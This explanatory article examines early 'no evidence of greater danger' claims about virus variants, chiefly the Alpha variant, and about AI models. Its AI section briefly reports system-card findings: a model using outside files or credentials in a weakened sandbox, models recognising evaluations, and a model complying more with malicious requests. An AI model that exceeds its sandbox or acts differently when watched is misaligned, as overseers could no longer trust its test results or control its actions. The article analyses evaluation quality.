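# How far to trust early findings that a new pathogen or AI model is no more dangerous

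## What does "no evidence that it is more dangerous" mean?

Health agencies assess new variants of a virus as they spread, and the companies that build large AI models test each new model before release. In both fields, the first public statement is often that nobody has found an increase in danger. This reassurance may be based on a lot of work or almost none, and the wording is much the same either way.

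On 23 May 2025 the World Health Organization (WHO) evaluated NB.1.8.1, a new variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and concluded that "current data do not indicate that this variant leads to more severe illness" than the others circulating at the time (WHO, 2025). On 22 September 2026 the AI company Anthropic released the language model Claude Opus 5.5 with a system card, the safety report that developers publish with a model. Anthropic wrote of the model's skill at attacking computer systems, "We see no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities" (*System Card*, 2026). British officials had said something similar in December 2020 about the COVID-19 variant later named Alpha.

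Both sentences mean only that somebody has not seen an increase in danger. This can be true when nobody has looked, when a weak study found nothing, or when a strong study showed that any increase must be small.

### The same words, three situations

The evidence behind the NB.1.8.1 sentence was thin because the region that could have shown most about the variant's severity was reporting little of the data needed to judge it. The variant was increasing cases and hospital admissions in parts of WHO's Western Pacific region, according to CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre that runs a news service. But WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2025), with data to 11 May, described the region's reporting of COVID-19 hospitalisations, intensive-care admissions and deaths as very limited, and too limited to judge the impact on health systems.

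Something similar happened in August 2023 with a variant called EG.5. Leo and Tétrault-Farber (2023), in *WHO classifies EG.5 as Covid-19 'variant of interest'*, quoted WHO's technical lead, Maria Van Kerkhove: "We don't detect a change in severity." They also reported the director-general's complaint that only 11% of countries were supplying figures on hospital and intensive-care admissions. WHO (2023) was more candid in its formal evaluation. It rated the severity risk low because there were "no reports of elevated disease severity", but graded its confidence in that rating as low. It graded its confidence as high for the variant's growth advantage, which several groups had estimated in several countries. Grading confidence separately helps readers, provided that news reports include it. Leo and Tétrault-Farber's report does not mention the low confidence on severity.

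Of these cases, the most recent comes closest to one in which nobody had looked. On 19 November 2026, WHO assessed the variant PJ.2.1 and rated the added global risk as low, with low confidence. IBTimes UK's *New COVID Variant* reports that the agency considered the comparative clinical evidence insufficient to determine whether PJ.2.1 caused more severe disease. Five days later, the Pan American Health Organization said that there was no evidence of greater severity, according to Republic World's *New Covid Variant 'Perijove' Spreads To 18 Countries* (2026). Both statements are accurate, but most people would find the second more comforting. Meanwhile, WHO was asking countries to compare hospital stays, oxygen support, intensive care and deaths between patients with PJ.2.1 and patients with other variants, according to Discover Magazine's *A New COVID-19 Variant PJ.2.1 Is Spreading Across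 the U.S*. Those comparisons could show whether PJ.2.1 causes more severe disease.

Wording can become firmer while gaps in the data remain. WHO's *COVID-19 Global Risk Assessment*, covering the end of 2025, said that the variants then dominant "do not result in increased disease severity" compared with other Omicron strains. WHO had several years of stable intensive-care and hospital-death figures to support this, more than it had for EG.5. But it immediately added that gaps in surveillance and limited reporting, especially from poorer countries, were undermining its assessment.

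### What a small study can miss

Suppose doctors compare 200 people infected with an old variant and 200 infected with a new one, and the two groups are similar in age and vaccination. Eight people in the first group (4%) and ten in the second (5%) go into hospital. Chance can easily produce a gap of that size, so the doctors have a null result, meaning they did not detect the effect they were looking for.

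The 95% confidence interval for the difference in admission rates, meaning the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 3 percentage points lower with the new variant to about 5 points higher. The doctors' figures are therefore compatible with a true admission rate of 9%, more than twice the old rate of 4%. The study also had low power, which is the probability of detecting an increase of a given size if the increase is real. If the new variant had doubled the admission rate from 4% to 8%, a study of this size would have detected the increase only about four times in ten.

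If each group instead had 20,000 people, with admission rates of 4.0% and 4.1%, the result would still be null, but the interval would run from about 0.3 points lower to 0.5 points higher, and the study would almost certainly have detected a doubling. If nobody had sequenced the patients' samples, there would be no groups to compare. In all three cases, a spokesman could truthfully say that there is no evidence that the new variant is more dangerous.

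Even that sentence is too generous for the small study, because ten admissions against eight point weakly towards an increase. *Common misinterpretations of statistical significance and P-values in dairy research* uses a thought experiment in which the same study is repeated many times with the same result. If the doctors kept finding 5% against 4% until they had 20,000 people in each group, the interval would run from about 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points above zero, and everyone would call it evidence, a small part of which came from the first 400 patients.

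Medical statisticians have complained about this for decades. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, objected to calling a trial "negative" when it shows no significant difference, since usually the trial has only failed to settle the matter. Their example was a trial that compared two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins, the drug octreotide and injections that close the veins (sclerotherapy). The investigators enrolled 100 patients although a calculation had called for 1,800, so they had only a 5% chance of a significant result if the difference they considered worthwhile existed. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, though the confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

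Many other trials had the same weakness. Altman and Bland cited a survey of 71 "negative" trials from the late 1970s, of which only 30% were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference between treatments. They also described how doctors were slow to appreciate the value of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack because only five of 24 trials reached significance on their own. The pooled results showed a 22% reduction in mortality.

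Altman and Bland advised anyone who hears that "there is no evidence that A causes B" to ask first whether there is any information at all, and if there is, to look for the size of the association and the uncertainty around it. Their examples of doubtful assurances included those about the transmission of bovine spongiform encephalopathy, or mad cow disease, from cattle. Seven months later the British government announced a probable link with a fatal brain disease in people. Phil Alderson reused their title for an editorial in the same journal, the *BMJ*, in 2004, and the pair followed it with a letter on the remedy, *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*.

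A study can support a claim of "no more dangerous" only relative to a stated number. Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that the conventional significance test can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but never for it. *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results* describes the alternative, in which the researcher names the smallest effect that would matter and accepts "no effect" only if the whole interval lies inside that limit. For a claim about danger, the limit is the margin, which is the largest increase one would still accept as "no more dangerous". The study of 40,000 people meets a margin of one percentage point, but the study of 400 does not. Neither meets a margin of a quarter of a point.

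Readers can also give a null result too little credit. In 2010, researchers were arguing over XMRV, a retrovirus that some had linked to chronic fatigue syndrome. One team tested properly blinded samples from patients and healthy people and did not find the virus. The team called its paper "Absence of evidence", but a retrovirus specialist, writing in *A cautionary tale of virus and disease*, thought the title too modest and held that the team had "found firm evidence of absence". *Interpreting Null Findings from Trials of Alcohol Brief Interventions* points out that when null results are read too cautiously, researchers may go on spending time and money on an effect that does not exist.

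### The parts of a complete claim

A checkable reassurance has six parts: the thing tested, the comparator (the older variant, model or tool it is compared with), the kind of harm, the margin, the test conditions and the date. Neither of the two opening sentences includes all six.

| Part | WHO on NB.1.8.1 | Anthropic on Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Thing tested | The variant | The model |
| Comparator | Other current variants | None |
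| Kind of harm | More severe illness | New kinds of cyberattack |
| Margin | None | None |
| Conditions | "Current data" | None in the sentence itself |
| Date | 23 May 2025 | 22 September 2026 |

The version of a model that is tested may not be the version that is released. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, one of Mowshowitz's regular commentaries on system cards, says that METR, an independent evaluator, was given an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released in November 2026. The difference was on the safe side here because METR had the more capable version, but it could as easily have been given a weaker one.

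The choice of comparator can make a new model look safer than it is. Anthropic reported that in biology Opus 5.5 "differed only modestly" from its earlier Claude Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 explains that the company makes that model directly available only to vetted users, so being no worse than it is a limited comfort. If each release is compared with the one before it, a series of small increases in danger can also be accepted. In one exercise, expert teams worked on research problems with a model's help, and graders estimated how long the work would have taken without it. The estimates were 8.4 working days for Opus 5.5 and 15 for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic judged that the newer model had still not crossed its next threshold for biological weapons. Mowshowitz agreed, but asked what higher number would have changed that judgment.

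Developers can supply the missing margin. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic wrote that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling, attributable to AI, in the pace of its own development. This claim can be tested, but the same caution about intervals applies. Mowshowitz cites a METR estimate of an acceleration of about 1.9 times, and potentially up to 3, for a different internal Anthropic model. The central figure is just under a doubling, but the upper end is well above it, so the estimate cannot rule out a doubling.

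"Dangerous" can also mean more than one thing. A variant that is no worse for each patient can still fill hospitals by infecting more people. WHO's evaluation of NB.1.8.1 reported rising hospitalisations but no sign of more severe illness. An AI model with no new dangerous abilities can still be more likely to comply with malicious requests. Anthropic saw no sign that Opus 5.5 could develop new kinds of attack, but the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model evaluated when Anthropic tested it as an agent without the extra safeguards used in production.

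The conditions of testing include anything about a test that might differ from conditions outside it. For a variant, one such condition is people's immunity from vaccines and past infections, which partly determines how ill it makes them. AI models add the difficulty of evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that, in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion that it was being evaluated more often than earlier recent Claude models did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes behaviour in real settings harder to predict, and also draws on other evidence, such as monitoring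 during training and external tests. Better conduct may explain the whole fall, but the sandbox figures alone cannot establish that.

The date to look for is the date of the data. On 3 December 2026, CIDRAP reported an American estimate that PJ.2.1 made up about 20% of sequenced viruses in the four weeks ending 24 October. Globally, the share of PJ.2.1 and its descendants had more than doubled in the four weeks to 1 November.

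Coverage, one measure of how thorough the tests were, is how much of the relevant range of harms, users and conditions they represented. For instance, one of Anthropic's cyber benchmarks consists of 1,829 vulnerabilities that others had already published, so it covers finding known flaws much better than inventing new attacks.

Elicitation means getting an AI model to show the most it can do, through prompting, tools, computing budget or further training. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network in all 12 attempts, and that the institute stressed that its results showed the minimum the models could do and set no upper limit.

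### Where variants and AI models differ

A reassurance that starts without supporting evidence can gain it within weeks, because every infected patient is a possible source of data and the variant stays much the same while the data arrive. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first said that there was "no evidence" that the JN.1 variant caused more severe disease. CBS News' *COVID variant JN.1 is not more severe, early CDC data suggests* reports that by the time JN.1 accounted for an estimated 85.7% of American cases, a CDC official could cite early hospital records suggesting that it did not. Immunity in the population changes in the meantime and the virus keeps mutating, but virologists give a sufficiently different offshoot a new name and assess it separately.

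An AI model can become more capable after testing. Its developer may train it further and keep the name. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for example, is OpenAI's separate safety report for an October update of two existing models. Better tools can have a similar effect without further training. Some of the expert teams' trouble with Mythos 5.2 came from the product and its tools, not necessarily from a limit in the model. Once someone fixes those tools, the same model may do more than it did in the test.

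## How was the first reassurance about the Alpha variant overturned?

In December 2020 British officials said they had no evidence that Alpha was more severe than earlier variants, but they had almost no data on deaths. Public Health England, then England's public health agency, next compared Alpha patients with others for the first time and found no significant difference. The study was too small to detect the increase in deaths that larger studies later found. By 11 February 2021 the officials' advisers thought it likely that Alpha raised the risk of hospital admission and death.

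### How "insufficient data" became "no evidence"

PHE noticed the variant in late November while investigating why infections in Kent were not falling despite national restrictions. On 17 December the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advises the British government in a crisis, saw "no evidence to suggest any difference in severity" (*SAGE 73 minutes*, 2021).

A more specialised committee, the government's advisory group on new respiratory viruses, met the next day. NERVTAG (2020) had moderate confidence that the variant spread substantially faster, partly because its growth rate in genomic data was 71% higher than that of other variants. On severity, it found "insufficient data to draw any conclusion". It knew of four deaths in around 1,000 cases but had nothing to compare them with, and it expected better figures the following week. PHE's own grading, in *New SARS-COV-2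 variant information and risk assessment*, was "insufficient information".

On 19 December, Johnson (2020) said in *Prime Minister's statement on coronavirus (COVID-19)* that NERVTAG had spent several days analysing the variant. In his next sentence he said there was "no evidence the variant causes more severe illness or higher mortality", and he repeated the point later in the speech. NERVTAG had said that it could not tell, but a listener would naturally have taken Johnson's claim as the committee's finding. Whitty, England's Chief Medical Officer, wrote in *Statement from Chief Medical Officer, Professor Chris Whitty, about new strain* that there was no current evidence of higher mortality, "although urgent work is underway to confirm this", but that work could equally have refuted it.

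These statements also got important things right. Johnson called the data early and subject to review. On 20 December, the UK government's *information about the new virus variant* explained that mortality is "a lagging indicator" and would need continued monitoring over the coming weeks. The government also acted without waiting for proof of severity. Johnson announced a stay-at-home order for London and much of the south-east of England, starting the next day, because the variant was spreading so quickly.

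The European Union's disease agency, ECDC, gave a similar reassurance at the end of December. It wrote in *COVID-19 risk related to spread of new SARS-CoV-2 variants EU/EEA* that "no increase in infection severity has so far been identified".

### The first comparison

Later in December, PHE's second technical briefing on Alpha, *Investigation of novel SARS-CoV-2 variant*, included the comparison that NERVTAG had been waiting for. Laboratories had by then identified 2,693 Alpha cases by sequencing. PHE paired 1,769 of them one to one with people infected by other variants, matched on age group, sex, local authority and two-week testing period. Both groups were fairly young, with median ages of 36 and 35.

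Sixteen of the Alpha patients (0.9%) went into hospital after their test, against 26 of the others (1.5%). This difference suggested that Alpha was milder, but it was not statistically significant (p=0.162). PHE counted deaths only among the 2,700 people who had been tested at least 28 days earlier. Twelve of 1,340 Alpha patients died (0.89%), against 10 of 1,360 others (0.73%). PHE reported an odds ratio of 1.21 with p=0.65. The odds ratio is the odds of dying in the Alpha group divided by the odds in the other group, and for rare events it nearly equals the ratio of the two risks. The p-value means that, if the variants were equally deadly, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about two times in three.

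PHE printed no confidence interval, but its counts are enough to calculate one. For an odds ratio, the standard error on the logarithmic scale is the square root of the sum of one over each count:

√(1/12 + 1/10 + 1/1,328 + 1/1,350) ≈ 0.43

The two large counts, of survivors, add almost nothing to the sum. The study's precision therefore depended on its 22 deaths, even though it included thousands of people. The 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to about 2.8, so the data were compatible with anything from Alpha halving the risk of death to Alpha nearly tripling it.

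The study's power can be estimated in the same way. If Alpha multiplied the risk of death by 1.65, the figure PHE would reach in January, a study of this size would have on average about 16 deaths among the Alpha patients and 10 among the others, and it would find a significant difference only about one time in four. To raise that to four times in five, PHE would have needed roughly 6,600 people in each group, about five times as many as it had. These are calculations from the published counts, and the briefing gives neither the interval nor the power.

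The hospital figures had a different weakness, which was that they were incomplete. The same method gives a confidence interval of about 0.3 to 1.1 for the odds ratio, which seems to exclude any sizeable increase in admissions, but later studies found one. A confidence interval allows for chance but not for missing records, and PHE had warned in the briefing that its 42 admissions were a minimum because hospital data came in late. Someone who checked only the interval would have been misled by the figures for admissions, though not by those for deaths.

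PHE accurately summed up its results as "no statistically significant difference". *Brief note on SARS-CoV-2 variants* (Horby, Barclay and Huntley, 2021), written for SAGE's meeting of 14 January, then said more loosely that there was "no evidence that this variant is associated with changes in disease severity". It cited PHE's briefing and an early modelling paper. There was now a study to cite for the phrase, but the few deaths in PHE's study were slightly more common among people with the variant.

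### A larger cohort gives two answers

Sequencing was slow and covered only a small fraction of cases, but a PCR test used by three large UK laboratories provided a faster way to find Alpha. The test looks for several of the virus's genes, and a deletion in Alpha's genome makes it miss one of them, the S gene. When PHE checked this against 14,950 sequenced samples, the test had missed the S gene in 1,831 of the 1,843 samples with the deletion and in only seven of the 13,107 without it.

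Other lineages carry the same deletion, so the signal was useful only once Alpha had become common. Alpha accounted for 3% of the sequences with the deletion in the week beginning 12 October and 98% by the week of 7 December. PHE therefore used tests from 23 November to 4 January for its next study, which gave it 92,207 matched pairs, about 50 times as many as before.

*Note on B.1.1.7 severity* (Horby, Huntley and colleagues, 2021) presented the results to SAGE on 21 January (B.1.1.7 is the scientific label for Alpha). PHE first counted 86 deaths among people with Alpha and 66 in the comparison group, a ratio of about 1.3 (interval 0.95 to 1.79). But many of these people had tested positive only days or weeks before the count, and some would die later.

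PHE tried the usual remedy, which is to keep only the people with a full 28 days of follow-up. This left 14,939 people with Alpha and 15,555 comparators, about a sixth of the cohort. Twenty-five of the people with Alpha and 26 of the comparators had died. The ratio of the death rates was 1.00, with an interval from 0.58 to 1.73.

The ratio of exactly 1.00 was weaker evidence of no difference than the sample of 30,000 people suggests, because the restriction had excluded two-thirds of the deaths and the interval still included increases of up to 73%. Horby and colleagues acknowledged that the restriction had reduced the study's power and "removed the excess death signal".

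On 19 January PHE linked the full cohort to the death records again and found 104 deaths within 28 days among people with Alpha and 65 among the comparators. The published risk ratio was 1.65, with an interval from 1.21 to 2.25 (dividing 104 by 65 gives 1.60). The study period had ended on 4 January, so the earlier count was less than three weeks old. Since that count, deaths had risen by 18 in the Alpha group and not at all among the comparators. Follow-up was still incomplete for anyone tested after 22 December.

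The two results are compatible, because 1.65 lies inside the interval around 1.00. Both analyses covered the same cohort and variant, but the number of deaths PHE could count had changed.

### "Realistic possibility"

PHE's result was one of several. On 15 January NERVTAG had received two papers that linked community tests to death records. A team at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine estimated that people with Alpha died at 1.35 times the rate of people with other variants (interval 1.08 to 1.68), based on 2,583 deaths among 1.2 million people tested. Imperial College London compared case fatality ratios, the share of detected cases that die, and found that Alpha's was 1.36 times as high by one method and 1.29 times by another. A University of Exeter team then reported a ratio of 1.91 (1.35 to 2.71).

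The researchers also tested other explanations. Alpha had spread just as hospitals were filling up, so its patients might have died more often because care was worse. The London School team adjusted for occupied ventilator beds and absent staff, and the estimate barely changed. Because Alpha spread faster, it might also have caused more outbreaks in care homes. Comparing people of the same age would then have meant comparing frail residents with healthier people living at home. But the increase also appeared in younger age groups, where care homes could not explain it.

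Horby and colleagues concluded that there was "a realistic possibility" that Alpha carried a higher risk of death. They had reasons for caution, even though all four teams' intervals excluded the possibility of no increase. The analyses drew on overlapping sets of the same tests and deaths, which covered only about 8% of all COVID-19 deaths in the period. Any bias in that data would have affected all four. PHE had also found no significant rise in hospital admissions in its larger cohort (a ratio of 1.07, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.33), although a more severe infection should cause one.

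The UK government's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment* sets out a standard scale for such phrases, in which "realistic possibility" means a probability from about 40% to just under 50%, and "likely" means about 55% to 75%. "No evidence" is not on the scale, and it is compatible with any step from "remote chance" to "likely". The NERVTAG paper attached no numbers to its wording, but Public Health Ontario's *Review of "NERVTAG Paper on COVID-19 variant of concern B.1.1.7"* (2021) interpreted it as 40% to 50% confidence.

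Most people do not know the scale by heart. The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski ran a quiz in which people gave a probability for each phrase in a list. His *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* reports that "realistic possibility" drew the widest spread of answers. *New UK variant may be linked to increased death rate* covers the Downing Street briefing on 22 January at which Johnson referred to the new data. His audience could have understood almost anything from a remote danger to a probable one.

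A second paper for SAGE's meeting of 21 January can cause confusion about when the advice changed. *Brief update on SARS-CoV-2 variants* (Horby, Barclay and Huntley, 2021) repeats, almost word for word, the previous week's sentence about "no evidence" of a change in severity. A few lines later, it adds that new severity data had been reported and refers SAGE to the separate paper, which contained the phrase "realistic possibility". The reassurance was therefore left over from 14 January. Peter Horby, who chaired NERVTAG, and Catherine Huntley co-wrote both papers, so the two sentences do not reflect the views of opposing groups.

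### Why studies of hospital patients found no increase

In January and February, researchers who studied people already in hospital repeatedly found that Alpha patients were no more likely to die than other patients. At one hospital trust with good records, members of a national network called CO-CIN compared 32 Alpha patients with 184 others and calculated an odds ratio for death of 0.63. Because there were so few patients, the interval ran from 0.20 to 1.69, which means the odds could have been much lower or substantially higher with Alpha. But larger hospital studies also found no overall increase in deaths, and sample size alone does not explain their results.

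Horby and colleagues gave the main reason in January, which was that a more severe variant may put more people in hospital without changing the chance of death among those admitted. Suppose that 10,000 people catch the old variant, 200 of them go into hospital and 40 of those die. Another 10,000 catch the new variant, 320 go into hospital and 64 die. Deaths among everyone infected have risen by 60%, but the death rate among hospital patients is 20% in both groups, so a study of hospital patients alone would find no difference, however many it included.

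By February there were enough studies to see this pattern. The figures below come from *Update note on B.1.1.7 severity* (Horby, Bell and colleagues, 2021).

| People compared | Outcome | Alpha relative to other variants (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Community cases, England | Death | 1.58 (1.40–1.79) |
| Community cases, England | Intensive-care admission | 1.44 (1.25–1.67) |
| People with a positive test, Scotland | Hospital admission | 1.63 (1.48–1.80) |
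| Hospital patients, nine sites | Death | 1.09 (0.86–1.36) |
| Hospital patients, 91 hospitals | Death | 0.67 (0.32–1.40) |
| Intensive-care patients | Death | 0.94 (0.82–1.09) |

The two intensive-care rows are the most informative, because the same research groups produced both. People who caught Alpha were more likely to need intensive care, but those admitted died at about the same rate as other intensive-care patients.

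The explanation may not be complete. One analysis of local areas found about 1.4 times as many deaths per hospital admission when Alpha was the cause, which would mean Alpha was also deadlier among hospital patients. Horby and colleagues advised caution about that figure because other factors affecting deaths were changing over the same weeks. In the nine-site study, later published as *SARS-CoV-2 lineage B.1.1.7 is associated with greater disease severity among hospitalised women*, the researchers did find higher mortality among women with Alpha, though not among men. That finding came from an exploratory subgroup analysis, which is weaker evidence than a comparison planned from the start.

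The hospital results also reached the public without the explanation. Researchers sequenced samples from 341 patients at two London hospitals in November and December 2020 and found that 58% had Alpha. After adjusting for age, ethnicity and other illnesses, they found no association between the variant and severe disease or death. Health Policy Watch reported this under the headline *UK COVID-19 Variant Not Linked to Severe Disease or Reinfection*. That was a fair summary for patients already in those two hospitals, but the study could not show whether Alpha made people more likely to need hospital care, which is the larger part of what most readers would understand by "severe".

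In the same article, Health Policy Watch reported another null result, this one from outside hospitals. Researchers found no association between Alpha and hospital admission in data from 36,000 users of a symptom-tracking app. They used the share of Alpha among sequenced tests, whereas the community studies linked each person's test to that person's later records. The app is also poorly suited to counting deaths because it depends on users reporting their own symptoms.

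### "Likely"

On 11 February, three weeks after the "realistic possibility" assessment, Horby and colleagues told SAGE it was "likely" that Alpha raised the risk of both hospital admission and death. *Eightieth SAGE meeting on COVID-19* (2021) records the change and adds that the absolute risk of death per infection remained low.

The assessment changed more because of new kinds of data than because of higher estimates. The January teams had all used much the same English tests and deaths, and Horby and colleagues now acknowledged that this had limited how certain anyone could be. Since then, two Scottish teams had linked tests to Scottish hospital and death records. One found a 63% higher risk of admission and a 37% higher risk of death, although the interval for death (1.02 to 1.84) only just excluded no difference. The other could not establish a difference in deaths alone (1.08, with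 an interval from 0.78 to 1.49), but found a 40% increase when it counted deaths and admissions together. The lack of a rise in admissions had been a reason for doubt in January, and researchers had now found a rise in a separate health system.

Fifty-four days after Johnson's speech, the advisers put the chance that Alpha was more dangerous somewhat above even on the government's scale, up from below even. The peer-reviewed estimates followed in March.

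### The published estimates

The Exeter team's study, *Risk of mortality in patients infected with SARS-CoV-2 variant of concern 202012/1* (Challen, Brooks-Pollock and colleagues, 2021), appeared in the *BMJ* on 10 March. It compared 54,906 pairs of people over 30 who had tested positive in the community, one with Alpha and one without. Each pair was matched on sex, ethnicity, deprivation, local authority, age to within five years and test date to within one day, so that both people would have faced hospitals under similar strain. In the Alpha group 227 people died, against 141 in the other. The hazard ratio, which compares death rates over the follow-up period, was 1.64, with a confidence interval from 1.32 to 2.04. There were 4.1 deaths per 1,000 detected cases in the Alpha group and 2.5 in the other.

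The team's first estimate, in January, was 1.91. It fell to 1.7 in February and 1.64 in March, and the interval narrowed each time. The first estimate was somewhat too high, but its interval already contained the final estimate.

The timing of the deaths helps to explain why the first analyses missed the higher risk. Challen and colleagues found no significant difference in death rates in the first 14 days after a test. From day 15 to day 28, people with Alpha died at 2.4 times the rate of the others. Officials who followed patients for only two weeks would have seen little or no difference, even in a large study.

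People with Alpha also tended to have more virus in their samples. If this was only because they took their tests at a different stage of the illness, it could bias the comparison. When the team adjusted for the amount of virus, the hazard ratio fell to 1.37 (1.09 to 1.72). But a higher viral load may be one of the ways Alpha kills, so the adjustment may remove part of the real effect.

Two other teams reached similar figures. *Case fatality risk of the SARS-CoV-2 variant of concern* (Grint, Wing and colleagues, 2021) adjusted for patients' other illnesses, which earlier reports had not done, and estimated a hazard ratio for death of 1.67 (1.34 to 2.09). *Increased mortality in community-tested cases of SARS-CoV-2 lineage B.1.1.7* (Davies, Jarvis and colleagues, 2021) drew on 4,945 deaths and found the hazard of death to be 55% higher (39% to 72%). All three teams identified Alpha by the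 missing S gene signal in English tests from the same winter, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across three separate populations would be. *Biological Properties of SARS-CoV-2 Variants* cites an English study by Nyberg and colleagues, who found the risk of hospital admission to be 1.52 times as high (1.47 to 1.57).

In May 2022 PHE's original team also published a fuller version of the first study, *Assessment of mortality and hospital admissions associated with confirmed infection with SARS-CoV-2* (Dabrera, Allen and colleagues, 2022). They again used only cases confirmed by sequencing, which identifies the variant more reliably than the S gene signal, and they waited for the late hospital records. Among 2,821 matched pairs, 76 people with Alpha went into hospital within 14 days, compared with 55 of the others. In December the team had found the opposite, with 16 admissions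 for Alpha and 26 for the others. Late records probably account for much of the reversal, although the new cohort was also larger and ran to the end of the month.

The matched comparison still fell just short of significance (odds ratio 1.39, interval 0.98 to 1.98). The team had to discard more than half of the Alpha cases in matching because too few similar people had other variants. When they analysed all the sequenced cases with usable records, about 60,000 people, and adjusted for age, ethnicity, week of test and other factors, they found that Alpha raised the risk of hospital admission by 34% (interval 7% to 66%).

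The same team still found no significant difference in deaths, with an adjusted hazard ratio of 1.06 (interval 0.82 to 1.38). Dabrera and colleagues suggested that they had less power than the much larger S gene studies. That may partly explain why their result was lower than the *BMJ* estimate of 1.64, but it does not easily explain the whole gap, because that estimate is above the top of their interval. The choice of patients may also matter. The S gene studies covered only community tests, whereas about four-fifths of the deaths in this dataset were among people tested by hospitals and other clinical services, many of them probably already seriously ill. If so, part of the comparison had the same limitation as the studies on the wards.

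## Why do first assessments of an outbreak go wrong, and how often?

First assessments often go wrong because deaths lag behind cases, which makes a growing outbreak look less deadly than it is. They also go wrong when nobody is looking for the harm that matters, or when officials pass on findings they have not checked. Counting mainly the sickest patients, by contrast, makes a disease look worse than it is. It is harder to say how often reassurances fail. Four reassurances about COVID-19 variants between 2023 and mid-2025 appear to have been correct, but there was so little data that an error could have gone unnoticed.

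### Deaths lag behind cases

Alpha's higher death rate became visible only from the third week after a positive test. In a growing outbreak, a delay like this makes the case fatality ratio look too low, because many of the people counted have only just fallen ill.

Suppose a disease kills 10% of detected cases, always two weeks after detection, and total cases double every week. If there were 1,000 cases two weeks ago, there are 4,000 today. So far 100 people have died, all of them among the first 1,000 cases. Dividing 100 deaths by 4,000 cases gives 2.5%, a quarter of the true figure, even though officials have counted correctly.

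The error depends on how many times cases double during the delay. With one doubling, the ratio is half the true figure, and with four, it is a sixteenth. When the outbreak slows, the ratio rises towards the true figure, although the disease has not changed.

Real delays vary from patient to patient, which makes the error smaller because some people die early. Nishiura, Klinkenberg and colleagues (2009), in *Early Epidemiological Assessment of the Virulence of Emerging Infectious Diseases*, give a formula for delays that follow an exponential distribution, a simple model in which many deaths come soon and a few come very late. The share of the true figure that the ratio shows is then:

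1 / (1 + rT)

Here r is the daily growth rate and T is the average delay in days. With weekly doubling, r is about 0.099, so with an average delay of 14 days the ratio would be 42% of the true figure instead of 25%. Dividing the ratio by 0.42 corrects for the delay.

The same delay distorts comparisons between variants. Suppose an old and a new variant both kill 10% of cases after exactly two weeks, but cases of the old one have been steady for months while cases of the new one double weekly. Deaths so far will be close to 10% of cases for the old variant but only 2.5% for the new one, making the new variant look four times milder. Researchers can avoid this by comparing people who tested positive on the same date, as the Exeter team did for Alpha, because deaths in both groups have then had the same time to occur.

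### SARS in 2003

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), caused by a previously unknown coronavirus, spread from China to other countries in early 2003. Health officials first estimated that it killed less than 4% of patients and later said 6% to 7%, according to CIDRAP's *Estimates of SARS death rates revised upward* (2003). On 7 May, WHO raised its estimate to 14% to 15%, although dividing the 495 deaths it had counted by the 6,903 cases reported by that day gave only 7.2%.

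The U.S. Embassy in Tokyo's *U.N. Health Agency Puts Overall SARS Death Rate at 14-15 Percent* reprints a WHO announcement comparing three ways to estimate the death rate. Dividing deaths by cases gave too low a figure because many patients were still ill. Counting only patients who had died or recovered gave 11% to 17% in Hong Kong, but WHO expected this to be too high because deaths generally came sooner than recoveries. The third method, survival analysis, accounts for how long each patient has been ill, including those whose outcome is still unknown. It gave 14% in Singapore and 15% in Hong Kong.

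The second method can work well when deaths and recoveries take equally long. Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues later tested it on Hong Kong's records in *Methods for Estimating the Case Fatality Ratio* (2005). Patients in those records spent an average of 23 days in hospital whether they died or went home, and the method gave reasonable estimates on most of the dates checked.

Deaths divided by cases rose throughout the outbreak. Yip, Lau and colleagues, in *A Chain Multinomial Model for Estimating the Real-Time Fatality Rate*, list WHO's figures for Hong Kong:

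| Date in 2003 | Deaths divided by cases |
|---|---|
| 30 March | 2.5% |
| 30 April | 9.9% |
| 25 May | 15.8% |
| 30 June | 17.0% |

Yip and colleagues attribute the rise to the method, not to any change in the disease. Ghani and colleagues recount that some people concluded at the time that the virus was becoming more lethal. The delay therefore made SARS look mild at first and then made it seem to get worse.

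In principle, the estimate could have been corrected much earlier. When Nishiura and colleagues applied their formula to Hong Kong's data up to 27 March, they got 18.1% (interval 10.5% to 28.1%), close to the final 17.2%. But they did this six years later, using an average of 35.9 days from falling ill to death, a figure nobody knows when a disease first appears. *Estimating the case fatality ratio for COVID-19 using a time-shifted distribution analysis* describes a method that estimates the delay by matching the curve of deaths to the earlier curve of cases. For Hong Kong, it gave reasonable results only from 17 April, when the uncorrected ratio was 5.3%. Its estimates from then on were between 12% and 17%.

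Corrections of this kind are least reliable at the start, when people most want an answer. In the first week of April, 86% of Hong Kong's patients had neither died nor recovered. Ghani and colleagues advise publishing a range instead of a single number when more than 60% of outcomes are unknown. Ge and Sun (2020) simulated a COVID-19 epidemic in *Estimation of Coronavirus Disease Case-Fatality Risk in Real Time* and found that all three methods they compared were biased early in the outbreak.

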